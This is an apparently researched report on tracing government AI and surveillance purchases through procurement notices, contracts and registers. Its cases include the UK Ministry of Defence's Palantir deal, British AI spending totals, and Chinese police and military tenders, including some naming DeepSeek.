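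Many other sensitive purchases come under the defence procurement directive, 2009/81/EC, which gives buyers more freedom to negotiate and protect secrets but still generally requires them to publish notices on TED. It exempts contracts for intelligence activities, some joint research programmes between EU countries, contracts for which following the rules would reveal essential security information, and purchases from other governments. If a European army buys an American drone through the US government, US records of the purchase may therefore be better than European ones.

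Britain's Procurement Act 2023 doesn't apply to purchases by its three main intelligence agencies, MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. Other public bodies can exempt a contract if they decide that national security requires it. They can also publish a notice but withhold some of the information, either on national security grounds or because it is commercially sensitive and there is an overriding public interest in withholding it. They normally have to disclose that they are withholding something, and on which ground. A redaction in a published contract is therefore easier to investigate than an exempt contract with no notice.

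### Palantir and the Ministry of Defence

In December 2025 Britain's Ministry of Defence agreed to pay Palantir £240.6 million for three years of data analysis software and support. Four notices and documents covered the deal, which should have made it one of the best-documented military software purchases in Europe.

| Date | Record | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2025, 1:39pm | UK5 transparency notice | The plan to buy without competition, and the reasons |
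| 17 December 2025, 1:53pm | UK6 award notice | The decision, and a waiting period ending on 30 December |
| 23 January 2026 | UK7 contract details notice | The signing date, 30 December, and the performance indicators |
| Due by the end of March 2026 | Contract text | Still unpublished on 12 November |

The Ministry of Defence's *UK5* (2025) states that the MoD's data analysis runs on Palantir's architecture, which only Palantir can license and fully support. It says that changing supplier would mean rebuilding the system, getting new security approvals and retraining staff, and would disrupt current military operations and planning. This is good evidence that the armed forces were using the software, though officials had an incentive to stress how much they depended on it.

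The Ministry of Defence's *UK6* (2025) appeared 14 minutes later. The law requires a waiting period before a contract is signed so that other companies can challenge the award. In this case, the period lasted eight working days over Christmas.

The third notice, the Ministry of Defence's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026), describes software for "live operational decision making" but never mentions AI, so a search for "artificial intelligence" would miss it. Its product code, 48000000, is the general one for software. The MoD is supposed to report every three months on measures such as the platform's availability and how fast Palantir responds to problems. Those reports could show that the system is running, but probably not which units use it or for what.

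The notices also contain inconsistencies. The UK5 notice justifies the direct award on technical grounds. The UK7 notice cites a different ground, for certain defence contracts, but refers readers to the UK5 notice for an explanation. Both notices list the price as £240.6 million with and without VAT. Adding VAT at the standard rate would bring the price to about £289 million, so one of the figures is wrong unless the contract is free of VAT.

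The UK7 notice promised a redacted copy of the contract on request, but Amin (2026), in *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract*, pointed out that the law requires publication. When the newsletter Democracy for Sale contacted the MoD, an official blamed an "admin error" and said the department had no particular reason for withholding the contract. The MoD then promised to publish it "imminently", but by 12 November it was more than seven months late. Amin also cites Transparency International's finding that public bodies had not published three in ten contracts signed under the act, so a missing British contract is weak evidence of secrecy.

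The Ministry of Defence's earlier agreement with Palantir covered three years from December 2022 at about £75 million, less than a third of the new price, according to a copy of the notice, *Palantir Technologies UK Ltd / UK MoD Enterprise Agreement* (2023). The MoD published the notice in April 2023, more than four months after the contract began. It also awarded this contract directly, without advertising it, according to Empty City's *Land and Expand*. The old contract ended on 30 November 2025 and the new one started on 1 April 2026. If the MoD kept using the software in between, there should be an extension or another contract to look for.

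The published contracts also don't cover all of the MoD's spending on Palantir. Amin reports that the *Financial Times* found another £186 million outside them over the past decade. Colbert (2026), in *Revealed*, puts the total that the whole British public sector has spent or agreed to spend with the company at £992 million or more. This total combines payments with commitments, so it isn't directly comparable with either earlier figure.

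Requests under the UK's Freedom of Information Act revealed that the Ministry of Defence (MoD) had asked Palantir to lead a review of the ministry's software buying, which no procurement notice would have shown (Amin and Geoghegan, *Revealed*, 2026). The company's recommendations included relaxing scrutiny of new deals and expanding existing contracts without fresh competition. The MoD rejected only one of the review's 35 recommendations outright. If it expands more existing contracts, it will be important to track contract changes as well as new awards.

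### The £1.17 billion figure

The most quoted total for British AI purchases in 2025 is £1.17 billion, which comes from Tussell, a company that sells data on public contracts. SUPC (2026), a purchasing consortium for universities, repeated the figure in February. Tussell's latest count, in *UK Public Sector AI Procurement Tracker* (Piggott, 2026), is £1.18 billion for 520 contracts. The slight increase may come from notices that buyers published late.

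Tussell collects official procurement data and keeps awards whose title or description contains keywords for AI capabilities, products or companies. It then uses ChatGPT, with human oversight, to sort the contracts by purpose. The keyword search, like CSET's search for Microsoft's Azure, can pick up work that doesn't involve AI.

Tussell's total for 2025 is the value of contracts awarded, not money spent that year. Computing's *UK government has awarded £573m in AI contracts this year* made the same point about Tussell's figure for the first half of 2025, because some of the deals run for several years. For example, if Tussell counted the MoD's agreement with Palantir in 2025, it made up about a fifth of the year's total, even though the work didn't start until April 2026.

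Large contracts that are only partly about AI can also dominate the figures. A £1 billion supercomputer for the Met Office, the national weather service, accounts for most of the £1.15 billion that Tussell counted in 2021. Blackpool Council and the German construction company Hochtief each appear in the rankings with £300 million, and Transport for London and the transport technology company Init each appear with £259 million. The matching amounts suggest two large contracts, and AI could be a small part of either. Tussell's keyword-based definition, which it calls "prudently narrow", doesn't prevent this problem if Tussell counts the full value of each contract that fits it.

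Tussell's *Public Sector AI Market Analysis 2026* (Pollard, 2026) gives a much lower figure for 2025, with 435 contracts worth £699 million. It appeared less than three weeks after SUPC quoted the £1.17 billion, so late notices are unlikely to explain the gap of almost £500 million. A different definition of AI is more likely. The tracker itself also shows two different totals for 2026 so far, £1.59 billion in one place and £1.54 billion in another.

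A wider definition can produce a total many times larger. Tracker Intelligence's *The UK public sector data and AI market committed £17.24 billion* covers about six months, but it includes data and analytics as well as AI. Other counts cover only part of the market. Good Law Project's *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026) used data from Sell to State to identify more than 280 uncontested AI deals since Labour took office in July 2024. Dividing that count by Tussell's number of contracts wouldn't give a reliable share of uncontested deals, because Sell to State and Tussell may define AI differently.

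All these totals probably miss some military spending. SAS's *‘Data Divide’ biggest barrier to Government’s AI plans says report*, which also used Tussell's data, warned that the Ministry of Defence's spending data is subject to security and confidentiality restrictions.

### Registers of AI systems

A register of AI systems could show what a public body uses even when its contracts are vague. The EU's AI Act creates one for high-risk systems, with duties for the companies that supply them and the public bodies that use them. But systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control, which would include a lie detector like iBorderCtrl, go into a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. The act doesn't cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so armies don't have to register it.

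The original start date for these duties was 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for these high-risk uses until as late as 2 December 2027, so it is important to check the start date in the current legal text before treating a missing entry as a breach. The original act also gave the EU's large border and asylum databases until the end of 2030 to comply if they were operating by August 2027. For police and border technology, the public will learn more from procurement notices than from this register.

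Britain has a public register, which public bodies add to by filling in a form called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The form covers how a tool works and what it is for, and has fields for the supplier's name and Companies House number, so the records are easier to match to contracts than those in the American inventories.

The UK government had published 59 algorithmic transparency records by May 2025, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). By April 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. By then, departments had met a target to publish records for all the relevant tools they had identified by March 2025. The target didn't cover tools they identified later, or the agencies and other public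 bodies attached to departments.

The scope also excludes many uses of AI. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires central government to record tools, including pilots, that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. A system that scores travellers for customs checks would need a record, but a civil servant's use of Microsoft Copilot to summarise meetings would not.

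The exemptions follow freedom of information law. Officials can describe sensitive details in general terms or mark a field as exempt, which shows readers that something is missing. If they would refuse to confirm or deny that a tool exists, they publish no record. The MoD is subject to the policy and appears on the register's list of organisations, but the public can't tell how many of its tools are missing for this reason.

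Police forces don't have to take part, and few do. The site's list of organisations, *Algorithmic transparency records*, has only two police entries. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology confirmed in its *Response* to a freedom of information request that it had received two police records. One covers a tool used by the Hampshire and Thames Valley forces, and the other covers West Midlands Police's analysis of sexual convictions.

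For *Automated Racism* (2025), Amnesty International UK sent FOI requests to police forces and found that at least 33 had used systems meant to predict crime. Of these, 32 had used them to predict where crime would happen and 11 to assess individuals. The register isn't necessarily missing 30 forces, because some of the systems may be out of use or too simple to count as AI. But the difference is large enough that a force's absence from the register is almost no evidence that it doesn't use AI.

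According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Doocey, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed a law in January 2026 requiring police forces to disclose any algorithmic tool that might affect people's rights. Without such a duty, researchers have to search for each force's purchases separately. According to the government's factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), forces in England and Wales have paid for most of their AI from their own core budgets, and the Home Office has added more than £50 million in direct grants since the 2024 election. A search of Home Office contracts would therefore miss much of what forces buy.

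## Tracking China's purchases through procurement notices

Procurement notices from Chinese police bureaus include detailed plans for watching the public. Chinese law requires agencies to keep records of bids and make them public, according to The New York Times' *China's expanding surveillance state* (2022). The notices give the product requirements and the budget so that companies know what to offer, and some explain at length why officials want the system. They are one of the best sources on surveillance in China because reporting on it from inside the country is difficult.

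*State of Surveillance* (2020), a report by ChinaFile, an Asia Society digital magazine, translates an example from Xiqiao, a township in Guangdong province. In July 2019 the local office for "stability maintenance" explained where it wanted new face recognition cameras, choosing the locations based on residents' likely movements and daily needs. Few of the American or European records described so far are nearly this detailed.

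### Where agencies post their notices

The main national site is the Chinese Government Procurement Network, which has notices dating back to 2001. It has separate pages for each stage of a purchase, from the first announcement to the winning bid, so a researcher has to match them to avoid counting one purchase several times. Agencies hire companies to run the bidding, and these companies write and post many of the documents, so the wording of a notice may not be the police's own.

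The national site doesn't have every notice. The New York Times describes bidding documents scattered across web pages that are hard to search. A city with few notices on the national site may have bought little, posted its notices elsewhere or taken them down.

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has its own procurement site, and state-owned arms companies also publish notices. Some military notices are classified, so outsiders can learn little about them. In a large collection from 2020, more than half of the early notices describing what a unit needed were confidential or secret, compared with about 12 percent of contract awards.

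### ChinaFile's count of surveillance notices

ChinaFile searched the national site for notices that had both a surveillance term, such as "facial recognition camera", and a buyer responsible for watching public spaces, such as a police bureau. It found 76,375 notices posted between June 2004 and May 2020. Of these, 22,061 announced a winning bidder, and about 7,000 had extra documents attached, some of them hundreds of pages long.

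The number of surveillance notices grew by nearly 1,900 percent from 2010 to 2019, according to ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways*. Some of that growth could come from officials posting a larger share of their purchases online. Dividing each year's count by all the notices on the site that year would help to separate this effect from a rise in surveillance purchases. ChinaFile made this comparison for a dip in surveillance notices in late 2019 and early 2020, and found that notices of every kind had fallen.

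The search terms also caused some false matches. *Ping'an* is part of the name of the "Safe Cities" surveillance programme, but it also means "peaceful" and appears in many place names. For its case studies of local budgets, ChinaFile used longer phrases and looked for them only in titles.

Searching by company name also misses purchases. ChinaFile's *Cameras and Software* reports that contracts usually go to third parties that buy the equipment and pass it on to the government. A search only for contracts won by the camera maker Hikvision would therefore miss many sales of its cameras, as with Google and Amazon in US records.

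The notices are better evidence of plans than of results. ChinaFile concluded that coordination among the country's millions of cameras was "partial at best" and that it was uncertain how well they worked. Its case studies came from the few hundred notices that explained their reasoning in depth, so they probably overrepresent offices with elaborate plans relative to those that simply ordered cameras.

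A companion study, ChinaFile's *Message Control*, used about 3,100 notices from 2007 to 2020 to examine software for monitoring public opinion online. The software was meant to help human censors rather than replace them.

### Testing whether unrest leads to purchases

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues used contract records to study whether Chinese police buy face recognition in response to unrest, whether the technology reduces later unrest, and whether the contracts help the companies that make it.

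They started with almost three million contracts from 2013 to 2019 in the finance ministry's procurement database. They matched the winning companies to a list of 7,837 Chinese makers of face recognition, rather than searching for product names, and found 28,023 contracts with police and other security bodies. One city police department in Heilongjiang province wanted a system that covered at least 30 million people, close to the population of the province.

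To measure unrest, they used GDELT, a project that uses software to extract events from news reports. They found 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020. They then compared prefectures, the level of government below the province, quarter by quarter.

Police bought more face recognition in the quarter after unrest. This doesn't prove that unrest was the reason, because a fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for cameras. Beraja and colleagues controlled for local government revenue and found that purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest.

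They also used the weather as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes the suspected cause without directly changing the result. Weather affects whether people protest but should have little to do with what police buy. Purchases rose after quarters when the weather made protests more likely, by a similar amount to the first estimate. This makes unrest a more convincing explanation than local wealth.

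The effect on later unrest is harder to measure. Police tend to buy face recognition where they expect trouble, so places that have it might see more protests even if it works. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how prefectures responded to weather that favours protest, and found that it led to less unrest where police had already bought more face recognition. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, which suggests that the result isn't just because some cities are richer or better run.

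To study the effect on companies, the researchers looked at the first police contract each one won in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Within two years, the company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 percent. The increase included software for commercial customers, and it was larger than after contracts with non-police agencies in places with similar unrest. Companies without contracts did not appear to lose out.

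These comparisons make the study much stronger than a simple correlation, but it could still be undermined. Weather might affect purchases in other ways, such as when storms damage cameras that police then replace. Police who bought face recognition also hired fewer officers and moved towards more skilled desk jobs, and places with unrest bought more high-resolution cameras. The fall in unrest could come from this wider change in policing, with the software playing only a small part.

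GDELT can count only the unrest that news organisations report. If police become better at keeping protests out of the news, recorded unrest will fall faster than real unrest. Beraja and colleagues argue that censors have generally left local unrest alone, and they found very similar levels of unrest in other sources, including Radio Free Asia. This supports the overall counts, but it doesn't show that coverage stayed the same after police bought the software.

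Choosing contracts by company can also include a Hikvision contract for ordinary cameras and miss face recognition bought through a third party. The split between police and other buyers needs checking because the study's text gives 6,557 contracts with non-police bodies, but its published averages imply about 18,700. The comparison with hospitals and schools depends on that split being right.

The main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments. These make up almost 40 percent of security AI contracts in Xinjiang, where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs, so the results may not apply to the most heavily policed part of the country. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

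### Military AI contracts

CSET has published three large studies of Chinese military procurement notices. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) covers contracts from 2020. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines who wins contracts, and *China’s Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines what the military asks for.

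| Study | Type of notice | Period | AI-related notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk and colleagues | Contract awards | April to November 2020 | 343 |
| McFaul and colleagues | Contract awards | 2023 and 2024 | 2,857 |
| Probasco and colleagues | Requests for proposals | 2023 and 2024 | More than 9,000 |

Fedasiuk and colleagues searched the titles of 18,354 public awards for 14 terms, such as "intelligent" and "unmanned". They got 523 matches and removed 180 that had little to do with AI, including some about military education that matched "learning". The remaining 343 were 1.9 percent of the total. About a third of the 343 were for autonomous or "intelligent" vehicles, mostly aircraft, and nearly a fifth were for intelligence and surveillance.

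Their best-known figure is that the PLA probably spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. They calculated it by applying AI's roughly 2 percent share of contracts to an estimated equipment budget of $86 billion. But only 205 of the AI contracts gave a price, averaging $240,000 and totaling about $49 million. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption that AI's share of spending matches its share of contracts, even though the dataset includes items as different in price as toilet seats and combat drones.

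Fedasiuk and colleagues call $1.6 billion a lower bound because the most expensive AI projects are probably secret. They may be right about the secrecy, but the real total could still be lower if AI contracts are smaller than the average equipment contract.

For the 2025 study, McFaul and colleagues combined a much longer list of keywords with an OpenAI language model. When the keywords and the model disagreed about a notice, a human reviewer decided. The title keywords included "data", "software" and "server", so the study relied heavily on the model and the reviewers to remove notices for ordinary computing. The study also defined AI broadly enough to include virtual reality and data collection.

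The researchers found 1,560 winning organisations and looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts. Of these, 243 were companies that didn't describe themselves as state-owned, and they won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. State-owned companies received more money, about $243 million compared with $101 million, though more than a fifth of the contracts in each group had no listed value. The top state-owned winner was the electronics group CETC, with 90 contracts.

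The label "not state-owned" relies on what companies say about themselves. iFlytek Digital, which won the most contracts in that group (20), was a subsidiary of the speech recognition company iFlytek until 2021. iFlytek reportedly sold its shares that year, but its executives were among the new owners. McFaul and colleagues expect that many of the other companies have informal or hidden ties to the state.

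The number of AI awards rose from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. The study gives the increase as 16 percent, but it is 20 percent. The study also used a wider definition and many more keywords than the earlier one, which found 343 contracts from eight months of 2020. Those changes could account for much of the difference between 343 and 1,249, so the two counts do not establish that military AI purchases more than tripled.

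Probasco and colleagues found unusually explicit requests, including one for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and others for face and gait recognition or for making deepfakes. They think the military is so open because it wants to reach commercial companies that have never worked for it. None of the requests was for a major weapons system, and most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. Those budgets and deadlines suggest they were experiments.

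There were about three times as many requests as awards in 2023 and 2024. This ratio can't be used to work out what share of requests led to contracts, because CSET's studies don't match requests to awards and the military may not have published every award.

### Tenders that name DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that could compete with leading American ones. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) reports that dozens of military procurement documents over six months explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models, and that private companies won most of the contracts.

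Reuters saw a dozen tenders that named DeepSeek and one that named Qwen, an Alibaba model, but could not verify all the tenders in Cheung and Lau's study (Reuters report, reprinted by Taipei Times, 2025).

Cheung and Lau write that the military site posts around 25,000 notices a day. If so, even dozens of tenders would be a tiny share of the total. But their figure is hard to reconcile with the 66,207 records CSET collected over eight months of 2020, fewer than 300 a day. CSET may have collected only some of the site's notices, or Cheung and Lau's figure may include old ones.

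Not all of the contracts show that the military uses DeepSeek. One of the largest went to 100 Trust, a company in Shanxi province whose military contracts were all for AI hardware. Those contracts are evidence that the military bought computers able to run such a model, but they don't show what it runs on them.

The evidence about police is even weaker because it comes mostly from articles in Chinese policing journals. Cheung and Lau describe most of the uses as pilots and write that police mainly use DeepSeek to draft documents and do other basic tasks. But their source for this is a 2024 book by the political scientist Minxin Pei, which came out before DeepSeek released R1. The book can support their point that Chinese policing relies heavily on manpower, but not a claim about how police used DeepSeek in 2025.

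*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 follow-up by McFaul and Bresnick, gives more examples. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui province wanted a cybersecurity training system that would work with "DeepSeek and other large models" and carry out "intelligent attack". In August, another unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate, write documents and analyse flight paths.

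Some officials, or the companies drafting their notices, may have added DeepSeek's name to make ordinary software projects look up to date. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* reports that local governments and companies across China were adopting generative AI within two months of R1's release. A request for "DeepSeek and other large models" is so broad that almost any supplier could meet it.

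Technical detail makes a notice more convincing. In May 2025 a military laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to run specific versions of DeepSeek and Qwen for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. The laboratory probably had a real project in mind, but it may not have got the chips. Since 2022 the United States has required export licences for its most powerful chips and has refused them for China by default, according to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026).

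McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American hardware between 2023 and 2026, and argue that looser export rules would help the Chinese military. They acknowledge that the notices can't show how many of these chips the military uses. In *Procurement Documents Reveal AI Chip Workarounds*, Cheung concluded that the export controls had been a meaningful constraint until January 2026. Both conclusions could be right, because a buyer who can't easily get a chip may keep asking for it.

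### What has disappeared from view

Probasco and colleagues say the notices behind the *Wish List* study are no longer online. For that reason, and because the documents are sensitive, the study quotes them without identifying them, so readers have to contact CSET to check the quotations. CSET did publish the raw contract data for *Harnessed Lightning*.

Notices on civilian sites also disappear, and The New York Times found that officials often took pages down quickly and without warning. ChinaFile's data include only 176 notices from Xinjiang, or 0.2 percent of the total, although the region has almost 2 percent of China's population and had an especially large surveillance build-up. ChinaFile thinks officials probably deleted some notices after news reports mentioned them. Publishing a story about one notice can therefore make later research harder, so related notices are worth saving before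 publication.

Some Chinese government sites also block connections from abroad, so a researcher outside China who can't load a page should try it from a connection inside the country before reporting that officials deleted it.

Other notices stay online but reveal little. In November 2023, Northwestern Polytechnical University won a contract worth almost $700,000 for "the Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm". Chinese military notices commonly use "a certain" in place of the name of a weapon or system. A 2020 notice for software to process foreign-language text listed the buyer only as an unspecified unit of the Strategic Support Force, then the military branch for space and cyber operations.

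The most sensitive purchases may never appear in public notices. McFaul and colleagues note that a company that does well on a public contract can gain access to invitation-only ones. If a company builds a $200,000 prototype under a public contract and then receives a $20 million order by invitation, the public record will show only the prototype.

Selective publication affects conclusions about who supplies the military. If the PLA publishes detailed requests mainly to attract new companies, those companies will win a larger share of published contracts than of all contracts. The large number of private winners is therefore good evidence that private companies take part in military AI, but weak evidence of their share of the work. A fall in the number of notices after 2024 could likewise reflect more secrecy rather than less buying. Atkinson and O'Bryan cite the selectiveness of procurement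 records as one reason to look for AI-written text in government publications instead.

### Chinese surveillance systems sold abroad

The same companies' sales to foreign governments are harder to trace. Beraja and colleagues found that companies became about three times as likely to start exporting after winning a police contract in a place with recent unrest. This is the best evidence that domestic police purchases help Chinese AI companies sell abroad. But the export data come from press releases, news reports and similar sources, and a company that has just won a police contract may attract more coverage. The exports could also include sales to private buyers, such as software for a shopping centre, so the finding doesn't show how often the buyer was a government.

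Customs data have the opposite weakness. They cover most goods but rarely show what the goods are for. The international customs code for security cameras, 8525, also covers consumer digital cameras and some broadcasting equipment. A country's imports under this code could double because shops installed more security cameras, even if its police bought none. Downloaded face recognition software may not pass through customs.

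Procurement records in the buying country are more useful because they can show the police force, the product and the price. A local installer may hold the contract, as often happens in China, so it helps to search both the technical specifications and the list of winning bidders for manufacturers such as Hikvision and Dahua.
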